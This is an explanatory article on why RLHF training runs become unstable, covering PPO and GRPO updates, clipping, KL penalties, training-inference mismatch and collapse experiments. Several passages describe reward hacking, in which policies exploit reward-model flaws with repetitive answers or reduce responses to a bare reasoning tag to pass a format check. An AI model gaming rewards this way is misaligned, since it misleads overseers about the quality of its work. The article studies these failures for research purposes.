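# Why Stable Training Matters in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

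## What does it mean for RLHF training to be stable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a numerical score and adjusts the model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard form of the method in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year.

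The adjusting can go wrong in several ways. Some runs improve for hundreds of steps and then fail, leaving a model that gives no usable answers. Others finish with a model that scores well but has become worse at mathematics. Sometimes two runs of the same program produce noticeably different models. People who train language models call a run "stable" when it avoids problems like these. They usually want stability because it keeps the model from getting worse or swinging back and forth, makes the result predictable, and saves computing power.

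### One run from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides an RLHF run into three steps. Engineers begin with a base model, which has only learned to continue text from the web. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals. In the first step, engineers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers, about 10,000 of them in the InstructGPT era.

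Next, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and people mark which they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores 1 higher, it is about 73%. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts.

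The last step is a loop. The language model, called the policy in this setting, writes responses, or rollouts, to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely, and the updated policy writes the next batch. RLHF differs from ordinary training on a fixed dataset because the policy produces its own training data. If one update damages the policy, the damaged policy writes the next batch.

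The loop tries to maximise this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For example, if a response scores 2.0 and the policy is 148 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. A plainer response that scores 1.8, and that the policy has made only 2.7 times as likely, loses just 0.1, for a higher net reward of 1.7. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and pushing its score too far eventually lowers the true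 quality, which is called overoptimisation.

### What happens in a single update

The algorithm updates the policy based on the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected for its prompt. The score alone is not enough, because a 2.0 is good on a prompt where the policy normally gets 1.0 and bad on one where it normally gets 3.0.

The two common algorithms get the expected score in different ways. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict the final reward from each point in the response. In one of Lambert's illustrations a response ends with a reward of 0.73. The value model predicted 0.45 at the first token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 0.71 near the end, so the advantage shrinks from 0.28 to 0.02 as the outcome becomes obvious. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek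 introduced, does without this extra network and the memory it takes up. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes every token of the best response more likely and every token of the worst one less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing.

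There is a complication. Writing responses is slow, so engineers commonly take between one and four update steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy under training is no longer the policy that wrote the responses. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each token by its importance ratio: the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A ratio far from 1 can cause a destructively large update, so PPO and GRPO both clip it. For each token they maximise

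$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2.

Suppose a token in the best response above has an advantage of 1.41 and an original probability of 0.20. The ratio starts at 1. If the first step raises the probability to 0.23, the ratio becomes 1.15. This is inside the limit, so the next step raises the probability again, to 0.26, and the ratio becomes 1.30. The token's contribution is now capped at 1.2 × 1.41, or about 1.70, so the token gets no further push upwards. In the worst response, a token that began at 0.50 gets no further push downwards once its probability has dropped below 0.40.

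Once a token's probability has moved past the clipping limit, clipping stops pushing it further but doesn't bring it back. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can still move it. Clipping also measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty measures distance from the starting model. Many small updates, each within the clipping range, can therefore still take the policy far from the starting model.

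### A definition, and what it leaves open

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, by Zheng, Lin and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), defines training as stable when training reward and benchmark scores improve steadily and the model's internal state "evolves smoothly and without abrupt shifts". The team tracks the internal state with two measurements. One is entropy, or how spread out the policy's choice of next token is. When entropy is near zero, the policy almost always picks the same token in a given context. The other is the KL divergence between the token probabilities computed by two programs, one that generates responses and one that computes updates. The probabilities differ slightly even when both programs use the same weights, and a sharp rise in this gap often accompanies a collapse.

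The internal-state half of the definition seems more useful, because entropy or the software gap may change before the scores do. The requirement of steady improvement is a bit too strict. A run that has learned everything it can from its data and then stops improving for a thousand steps would fail it, though nothing has gone wrong. The Qwen team also worked with maths problems and a reward of 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, so the training reward and the benchmark scores measured nearly the same thing. With a reward model, the two can diverge, and a run may then meet half of the definition and fail the other half.

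*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats learning stability more broadly, as whether repeated updates keep producing useful learning without too much drift, a loss of exploration, or "ineffective gradients". The last of these problems can occur in a run that shows no spikes. If all the responses in a GRPO group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, so a run full of such groups makes no progress.

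*JustRL* (2025) describes a healthy run, in which a small model of 1.5 billion parameters was trained on maths problems for 4,000 steps. The mean reward climbed from about −0.6 to +0.4. Entropy hovered between 1.2 and 1.4, and responses shortened from around 7,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 without any penalty on length. The run avoided oscillating reward, policy collapse and runaway response length. The paper is rightly cautious about what smooth curves prove, since one good run doesn't show that the next one will be good.

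### Four things that people call stability

That caution points to a confusion in the word itself. Researchers use "stability" for at least four properties, and each needs its own test.

In the most familiar sense, training is stable if performance doesn't collapse during a run. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures collapse using drawdown, a term from finance for the drop from the highest score so far. If accuracy peaked at 60% and is now 45%, the drawdown is 15 points. The paper averages only the worst drawdowns in a run, so that a long calm stretch doesn't dilute the effect of a crash. It measures ordinary jitter as the spread of the middle half of the changes between consecutive evaluations.

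Deciding when a drop counts as a collapse is harder, and researchers use different thresholds. *Two is better than one* (2026), which studies rewards computed without correct answers to check against, places collapse at the first checkpoint after the peak where accuracy falls below half of the peak. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which studies reasoning models trained on checked answers, counts a run as collapsed when its reasoning becomes very short (under 500 tokens on one maths test) and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. A model that slides from 80% to 70% and stays there with very short reasoning has collapsed by the 200-step rule but not by the half-of-peak rule. A claim that a method "prevents collapse" therefore means little unless the reader knows the threshold.

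Claims that training is smooth need similar care. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), one of the few papers to measure smoothness with a preference reward, reports that its method cut the swings in the training objective by an order of magnitude, from 0.0113 to 0.0010 over the first 1,000 steps. But these are averages, and the result is suggestive at best because their spreads (0.034 and 0.013) are larger than the averages and the experiment used only three seeds.

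Retention has to be checked separately, because a policy can earn steadily more reward while losing an ability that the reward doesn't measure. Giving the model the same tests before and after training can reveal such a loss. Lambert points out that scores on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions, barely move in this kind of training, so a fall of 10 to 20 points is a sign that something has broken badly. Smaller falls have to be compared with how much scores vary between runs of the same test. When the team behind the open model Olmo 3 tested the same models repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A one-point fall is therefore probably real on MMLU but could easily be chance on GPQA.

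The Qwen team reported a loss of this kind in 2023, after preference training improved human ratings of its models but lowered their benchmark scores. That training used DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons and skips the reward model and the sampling loop. Such losses aren't inevitable, though. By Lambert's account, the open model Tülu 3 kept its abilities across a broad set of tests after reinforcement learning on maths prompts alone.

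In a third sense, a training recipe is stable if changing the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, hardly changes the result. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) explicitly separates this from the stability of each individual run, which it aims to improve. The simplest measure of stability across seeds is the spread of final scores over several runs. Chan and colleagues also use the average of the worst runs.

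For language models, the spread between runs can be small or large. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained GRPO three times on maths problems and got averages of 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six benchmarks, while a variant of PPO scored between 50.4 and 51.2. By contrast, three GRPO runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which also used a verifiable reward, averaged 72% on one multiple-choice measure, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best seed scored 80%, so a team that trained only that seed would have published a figure 8 points above the average, with no way of knowing it. The values a model expresses also vary with the seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training methods on three models and found that a score for agreement with Democratic positions had a typical standard deviation between seeds of 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the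 model and method.

Fixing every setting doesn't remove the variation either, because the hardware and software don't always add numbers in the same order. *InftyThink+* (2026) ran one configuration three times on maths problems. The curves differed from step to step but followed the same trend and finished at similar scores. Most of these comparisons use three runs, which can reveal a large spread but are too few to rule one out.

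Finally, stability can mean tolerance of changed settings, which researchers test by changing a setting on purpose. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, while several algorithms were training a simulated running robot. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while two other algorithms with similar scores before the spike carried on. This result is only weak evidence of how fragile PPO is on a language model. In a closer case, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* added a penalty on response length thirty times weaker than the reward for a correct answer, and the policy degenerated by step 800.

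With a preference reward, stability seems to depend heavily on the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's team used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and needed a set of fixes to extend stable training from 350 steps to 950. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without the fixes. The two experiments also started from different language models, so the reward model may not fully explain the difference. Still, any claim that an algorithm is stable or unstable should name the reward it was trained on.

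Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee another. A recipe in which every seed collapses at step 500 is reproducible but useless. The smooth *JustRL* run could have come from a lucky seed. Chan and colleagues also found that the best-performing algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games were not always the most reliable.

### The case for stability as three claims

Once these meanings are apart, the usual argument for stable training turns into three claims that evidence can support or undermine.

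The first claim is that stable training prevents regression and oscillation. Regression means that a model becomes worse at something than an earlier version of itself, and oscillation means repeated swings that don't settle. Part of this claim is true by definition, since a run that collapses has made the model worse. The claim is interesting only for abilities the reward doesn't measure. If policies with smooth training curves lose as much mathematical ability or factual knowledge as policies with rough ones, then smoothness protects less than people suppose.

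The second is predictability. Zheng and colleagues want it because, if training reliably reaches the limit of what a base model can do, a lab can count on getting more ability by using more compute. For this to hold, runs that are internally stable must also produce similar results across seeds, and preferably across small changes in settings. Whether they do has to be tested, since runs could avoid collapse and still end with different results each time.

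The third claim is that stable training wastes less compute. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that faults often show up only after long training, when much of the compute has already been used. But some methods that prevent collapse slow down each step, and a strong KL penalty may keep the policy from improving as much as it could. These methods are worthwhile only if the compute they save outweighs such drawbacks.

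These claims mostly appear separately. In 2019, Chan and colleagues came closest to stating them in full. They argue that unpredictable swings can be costly or dangerous in real applications, that unstable training forces engineers to save and test the model more often to catch it at its peak, and that it wastes compute on an algorithm that forgets what it has learned. They add that large differences between runs make results unpredictable and force a long search for a good model. Their passage contains all the elements, but it is about reinforcement learning in general, where a policy usually learns from scratch. An RLHF policy starts with many abilities, so it has much more to lose, and it may also need to change less.

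### Learned rewards and checked rewards

Much of the best recent evidence on stability comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this checking function as replacing RLHF's reward model, partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward.

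Preference rewards and verifiable rewards cause different statistical problems. A review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), attributes the uncertainty of preference rewards to noise and disagreement in human judgments. Verifiable rewards are less noisy, but correct answers may be rare and the check captures only a narrow part of quality. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards also carry less risk of reward hacking than learned reward models. Some risk remains, however. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward from an error-prone checker rose while the share of correct answers fell.

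Findings from maths training about the importance ratio, clipping and the gap between sampling and training software should mostly hold for RLHF. PPO and GRPO take in a number for each response, and these parts work the same way whatever produced that number. Collapse also happens outside maths training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used preferences about summaries and helpful answers. The reward collapsed under one reinforcement learning method, but training was steady when the same objective was recast as weighted supervised fine-tuning.

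Findings that depend on the reward carry over much less well. A reward model can produce extreme outliers, which *Nemotron-Cascade* names as a cause of unstable RLHF, but a checker that gives only 1 or 0 can't. GRPO can also magnify small errors in a reward model's scores. If the four scores from earlier were 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 instead of 2, 1, 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation would still give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, even though the differences may now be only noise. A checker would give four equally good answers the same score, so they would cause no update.

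RLHF and training on verifiable rewards also differ in their use of the KL penalty. Lambert reports that many teams using verifiable rewards have removed it because their runs are long and their reward is harder to overoptimise. Without the penalty, a policy can move further from its starting model than a typical RLHF policy would, so some collapses in maths training may come from policies that RLHF never reaches. But a long, stable run on maths problems is not evidence that a reward model would stay reliable for as many steps.

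Differences between seeds are the hardest findings to apply from maths training to RLHF. A maths run has a fixed target, whereas an RLHF reward model is trained on a particular sample of human choices, and training it again would give a slightly different target. The spreads measured on maths problems therefore probably understate how much results vary when a lab repeats the full RLHF recipe from the comparisons onwards.

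## Why does this kind of training become unstable?

Most instability in RLHF arises because the policy generates its own training data. A model trained on a fixed dataset can usually recover from a bad update, because the next batch comes from the same dataset and corrects it. In RLHF, the algorithm can only move a damaged policy towards the best of its own responses, even if all of them are worse than those it generated before the bad update.

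Most bad updates do no lasting harm. If the damaged responses score lower than undamaged ones, the next few updates reverse the change. A run collapses when an error in one update causes a larger error in the next, and the errors keep growing.

### How one bad update leads to the next

Suppose the policy answers a prompt four times. Three ordinary answers score 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The fourth repeats one polite sentence twenty times and scores 6.0 because of a flaw in the reward model. If PPO's value model predicted 1.0, the ordinary answers have advantages of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, while the repetitive answer has an advantage of +5.0, so the policy update weights it fifty times as heavily as the best ordinary answer.

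GRPO reduces the outlier's advantage to +1.73 by dividing by the standard deviation. But the outlier raises the group's mean to 2.25, so all three ordinary answers have negative advantages of about −0.5 to −0.6. The update therefore makes the bad answer more likely and good answers less likely.

Clipping can't stop the first step on a batch, because every importance ratio starts at 1, well inside the limits. Engineers often cap the overall size of the gradient too, which shortens the step but doesn't correct its direction.

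Suppose the policy used to write repetitive answers 1% of the time and the update raises this to 3%. With four answers per prompt, the share of prompts that include at least one repetitive answer rises from about 4% to about 11%. Each of those prompts produces another push in the same direction, which makes repetitive answers more common still. When they reach 10% of answers, a third of prompts include at least one. Eventually almost every answer is repetitive, all four get nearly the same score, and the policy has no ordinary answers left to learn from. The run then can't recover by itself, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the policy still writes.

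A value model that lags behind the policy can start a similar loop even when the reward is good. For example, if the policy's average score has risen from 1.0 to 2.0 but the value model still predicts 1.0, a mediocre answer that scores 1.6 gets an advantage of +0.6 instead of −0.4. Nearly everything the policy writes now scores above the value model's prediction, so the update makes the policy more likely to give the same answers again, and its entropy falls.

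The opposite error is probably more dangerous. If quality drops and the value model still predicts the old level, nearly every answer has a negative advantage. Lowering a token's probability shifts that probability to other tokens, and nothing in the batch shows that those are better. They appear in the next batch, score badly, and widen the gap between predicted and actual quality. Zheng and colleagues left value models out of their analysis because they found it hard, perhaps impossible, to find a general way to get reliable ones.

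These examples are calculations from the update rule, not experimental results. The loop that researchers have measured most carefully starts with small errors in the importance ratio.

### An approximation that works only for small changes

A reward model or a checker scores a whole response, while the usual algorithms update one token at a time. Zheng and colleagues worked out when it is valid to use a whole-response score for token-by-token updates.

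An importance ratio corrects a single token. To learn correctly from a whole response, the algorithm should weight it by how much more likely the current policy is to write it than the policy that sampled it. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the correct weight is the product of all the token ratios. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is a small error, then

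$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = \prod_{t}(1+\delta_t)\;\approx\; 1+\sum_t \delta_t$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\mu$ is the policy that sampled the response. The product is hard to use because it varies enormously over long responses. Token-level training in effect replaces it with the sum on the right, which drops every term that multiplies two or more errors. This first-order approximation is accurate only while the errors are tiny.

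A $\delta_t$ of 0.001 is the relative difference between a probability of 0.5000 and one of 0.5005. If every token has this $\delta_t$, the product over 200 tokens is 1.22, close to the approximation of 1.20. Over 2,000 tokens, the product is about 7.4, but the approximation gives 3. Over 8,000 tokens, the product is nearly 3,000 and the approximation gives 9.

The effect on the update is even larger. The exact gradient for the 2,000-token response would multiply every token's contribution by 7.4, whereas the token-level gradient multiplies each one by that token's own ratio, 1.001.

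The example is a bad case because all the errors have the same sign. If half the tokens were off by +0.001 and half by −0.001, the product would be 0.999 and the approximation would hold almost perfectly. Random rounding errors partly cancel in this way, but errors from training cancel much less because an update tends to raise the probabilities of most tokens in a well-scored response together.

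### Where the errors come from

Zheng and colleagues split each token's ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the training-inference mismatch, which compares two programs running the same weights. The factor $\pi_{\text{now}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$ is policy staleness, which compares new weights with old ones in the same program. Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.50, and the training program gives it 0.51 with the same weights. After an update, the training program gives it 0.56. The mismatch is 1.02, the staleness is about 1.10, and the full ratio is 1.12.

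The two programs produce different results because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A computer that kept three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Sampling and training programs add in different orders because each uses the fastest method for its job, and the order can also change with the number of responses in a batch.

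The differences are usually tiny, but they are much larger for a few tokens. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, examined one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model's answer to a competition problem. The sampling program continued "The problem states" with "that", but in the training program, with the same weights, the most likely continuation was a colon and a line break. The average disagreement in their training runs was small, but the worst tokens in some batches differed by about 1.0 in log-probability, which means one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

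Staleness comes from taking several updates on each batch. Engineers do this because adding more processors doesn't make a long response faster to generate. Some systems also keep sampling while training continues, so several versions of the policy may each generate part of one response.

Both errors are worse in Mixture-of-Experts models. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A rounding difference that would barely matter in another model can change which experts the router selects. The token then passes through different weights, and its probability can change sharply. Staleness has the same effect, since an update can change the routing as well as the experts.

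*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Mixture-of-Experts models with an ordinary "dense" model, in which every token uses all the weights. In the dense model, the disagreements between the two programs stayed close to zero, about what rounding would produce. The Mixture-of-Experts model had some very large disagreements, which became more common as the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

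That tail makes correction difficult. Multiplying each token's update by its exact mismatch ratio removes the bias in principle, but a few huge ratios then dominate the batch. In Yu and colleagues' analysis of a trained model, the theoretical limit on the error was over twenty times higher with the exact correction than with no correction. Engineers therefore usually cap the ratio, which brings back a little bias but greatly reduces the noise.

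Routing replay records which experts a token used and forces the model to use the same ones during the update. In one version, the training program reuses its own earlier choices, which mainly reduces staleness. In the other, it reuses the sampling program's choices, which also reduces the mismatch. The drawback of both versions is that they train the model with experts its router would not have picked.

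### The Qwen experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on a Mixture-of-Experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,096 maths problems with a verifiable reward and tested it on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. They deliberately made the mismatch large by storing numbers in 8 bits (FP8) for sampling and 16 bits (BF16) for training. Their algorithm was close to the basic token-level formula, with clipping and a mismatch ratio truncated at 5.

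The first experiments used each batch for a single update, which removes staleness and leaves only the mismatch. With the importance-sampling correction, training was stable and reached the best scores. Without it, entropy dropped sharply and the run soon collapsed. Replaying the sampling program's routing didn't stabilize the uncorrected run. In the corrected run, it reduced the measured mismatch but didn't improve scores.

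The team also tried dividing each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO normally does. This makes a token in a 10,000-token response count a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. Training stayed stable, but the scores were worse.

This result complicates the team's own explanation. Length normalisation and leaving out the correction both break the first-order approximation, but only leaving out the correction caused a collapse. The approximation seems to be a better guide to whether training has the right target than to whether it will collapse, because a policy can move smoothly towards a slightly wrong target.

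The team then split each batch of responses into two, four or eight updates, which made both clipping and routing replay necessary. With two or four updates, leaving out either one made training collapse early and lowered the peak score. The better kind of replay depended on how stale the data was. With two updates, reusing the training program's routing worked better, perhaps because it leaves the first update unchanged. With four or eight, reusing the sampling program's routing worked better, and reusing the training program's routing could no longer keep training stable under heavy data reuse.

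The experiments used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in total, and they show a stark difference between collapse and stability. The finer rankings are less reliable because the paper reports no repeats with different seeds, and its finding that replay doesn't help with fresh data contradicts earlier work. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments were too short, at no more than 180 steps, and that 16-bit sampling made the test too easy. If so, the right training method depends on the precision a lab uses.

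### Is the mismatch a numerical fault or a product of training?

The Qwen results don't establish whether the mismatch is a software fault or whether training itself makes it grow. Better software should fix a software fault, but if training makes the mismatch grow, the size of the updates may matter more than exact arithmetic. Studies in 2026 found evidence for both explanations.

Zhong and colleagues made the strongest case for a software fault. They built a sampling program called VeXact that uses the same model code as the training program and always adds numbers in the same order, so its token probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used sampling program, on maths problems with a verifiable reward. To keep staleness from affecting the result, they used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes only one update from each batch.

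With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter Mixture-of-Experts model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same setup kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model also trained much more stably with VeXact. Since only the sampling program changed, the comparison is good evidence that mismatch alone can make a training run fail.

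The team next trained the small model with GRPO, which needs each token's old probability to compute its ratio. Engineers can either use the probability from the sampling program or recompute it in the training program. Both choices failed. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With the sampling program's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and didn't fall further. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93, and training was also stable with two other seeds.

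The two choices fail for different reasons. Recomputing compares the training program with itself, so the ratio leaves out the sampling program's error. This skews the update, most of all for tokens with negative advantages. Using the reported numbers fixes the comparison, but the update still optimises the training program's version of the policy, which is slightly different from the version that generates the responses. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

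Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the mismatch is an optimisation problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter dense model on about 13,000 maths problems, again with a verifiable reward and one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low and the run continued well past step 300. Rounding noise alone shouldn't depend on the learning rate, so they concluded that training was making the mismatch worse.

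They first point to the gradient, which kept growing when it should have shrunk as the model fitted the data. They take this as a sign that noise had begun to outweigh the signal. When the learning rate is small, the useful progress from each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the harm from noise is proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore slows progress about tenfold but reduces the harm about a hundredfold. They hypothesize that noisy updates push the weights into regions where tiny rounding differences cause large changes in probability.

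Response length also contributes to the instability. At around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient grows at most with the square of the length, so tripling the length allows up to nine times the error. They used the jump in length as a warning signal and began halving the learning rate some time after it. On the 4-billion-parameter model, halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, but doing so every 250 steps only delayed it.

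They also tested several common corrections. Truncating each token's ratio prevented the collapse. Most of the others only delayed it, and the eventual failure was worse than with no correction. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format that is more precise than BF16, didn't help.

The FP16 result is weaker evidence against a software fault than it looks. FP16 reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, so the experiment can't show what would happen without any mismatch. Also, the paper's measure of the mismatch adds up the errors over a whole response, so longer responses would raise it even if the error per token never changed.

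The two studies can be reconciled, although their titles seem to conflict. A collapse may need both a source of error and updates large enough to amplify it, in which case removing either one would prevent it. Zhong and colleagues removed the error, and Zhang and colleagues reduced the amplification.

Two papers from autumn 2026 help separate these factors. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained small models for 40 steps with a verifiable reward on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. In some runs, the sampling program used the current weights at low precision, which creates numerical error. In others, it used full 16-bit precision but kept the initial weights, which creates staleness.

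The numerical error stayed at roughly 2% per token throughout. The staleness error grew about a hundredfold. The best correction also depended on the source of the error, as the final accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters shows:

| Correction | Low-precision sampling | Out-of-date sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
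| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training on fresh, accurate samples. Score centering subtracts the average push that the wrong probabilities would give at each token. It works well when the error stays the same size, but not when the error grows. Training with PPO's clipping on out-of-date samples ended at 0%. In this setup, clipping measured change only from the start of the current batch, so it missed earlier changes made since the sampling program last received new weights.

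Li and colleagues also measured the feedback loop directly. When samples are out of date, the two policies differ by everything the training program has learned since the last synchronisation. This gap biases the next update, and the biased update widens the gap. When they used score centering, the bias grew in proportion to how far the weights had moved, and by step 40 it was 2.5 times as large as the normal noise in the gradient. The extra movement caused by the bias grew at an increasing rate, as expected from a feedback loop, whereas a constant bias would have made it grow at a steady rate.

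On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, importance sampling broke down at step 11. By then the ratios were so uneven that the effective sample size was less than half the batch size. Accuracy fell from 33.4% before training to 0.5% at the end. The team's method corrects the two errors separately and copies the new weights to the sampling program whenever the effective sample size drops to half the batch size. It reached 51.9% accuracy, not far from the 57.6% achieved with fresh samples.

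Forty steps are too few to rule out the slow growth that Zhang and colleagues saw across 300 steps. Still, the study clarifies the dispute. Numerical error comes from software and stays about the same over a short run, whereas staleness comes from training itself and has effects that make it worse.

Yu and colleagues add that numerical error often does only modest damage. They trained three Mixture-of-Experts models on grade-school maths problems and averaged accuracy over five maths tests. One model scored 28.9% before training. Training with no correction didn't collapse, and it raised the score to 31.0%. Their best correction, which truncates the ratio more tightly for tokens the model is already confident about, raised it to 34.8%.

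A badly chosen correction was far worse than no correction. When the team truncated every ratio at 1.13, average accuracy fell to 8.9%. When they also raised very small ratios, it fell to 6.0%. Some collapses that researchers attribute to mismatch may therefore come from the attempt to correct it.

On balance, the evidence suggests that numerical error can start a collapse, while the size of the updates and the age of the data determine how quickly it grows. But all these studies used problems with checkable answers, and most allowed responses of many thousands of tokens. RLHF responses are usually shorter, so small errors have less room to multiply. Mismatch is therefore probably less dangerous in RLHF than in these studies, while outlying rewards are probably more dangerous.

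### What happens without the KL penalty

In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared ten algorithms without the KL penalty that normally holds the policy near its starting model. They used each algorithm to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with the same settings and a verifiable reward. GRPO, a version of GRPO without clipping, and two similar methods, RLOO and REINFORCE++, all collapsed partway through training, and their importance ratios swung wildly.

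Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a gap in PPO's clipping rule, a rule GRPO also uses. Suppose a token has an advantage of −1, but updates to other tokens have made it ten times as likely as before. The rule takes the smaller of the unclipped value, −10, and the clipped value, −1.2, so it uses −10. The token's contribution to the gradient is then ten times as large as it should be. A few poor responses can therefore dominate an update.

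The other six algorithms stayed stable. Two were variants of GRPO. One adds a cap of 3 on the ratio when the advantage is negative, and the other adds a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies. The remaining four left the ratio out of the loss, so a token that had become ten times as likely got no extra weight in the update. CPGD, the team's own method, is one of these four and adds both clipping and the distance penalty.

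Removing the KL penalty is not enough on its own to cause a collapse, since six algorithms trained without it and did not collapse. The comparison included no runs with the penalty, so it can't show how many of the four failures the penalty would have prevented. It does show that clipping alone is a weak safeguard without the penalty.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Qwen experiments, in which leaving out a ratio caused the collapse, because the two teams removed different ratios. Liu and colleagues removed the ratio that corrects for staleness, while Zheng and colleagues removed the one that corrects for mismatch, in a setup with an unusually large mismatch. The Qwen team also truncated its mismatch ratio at 5 so that no single token could dominate an update. Both results fit the idea that ratios correct real errors but can destabilize training when they are very large.

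Two of the six stable algorithms, which used neither the ratio nor clipping, failed in another way. Their responses shrank until they were trivial. Some consisted only of the opening reasoning tag, which was enough to exploit the part of the reward that checks the format. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens in these experiments, but the policy stopped reasoning without it.

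## How does an unstable run make a model worse than it was?

When an RLHF run collapses, the model gets worse at the task people wanted the reward to measure, such as giving helpful answers. A model can also lose abilities the reward doesn't measure, such as translation, even while people like its answers more and more. Researchers call this second loss the alignment tax.

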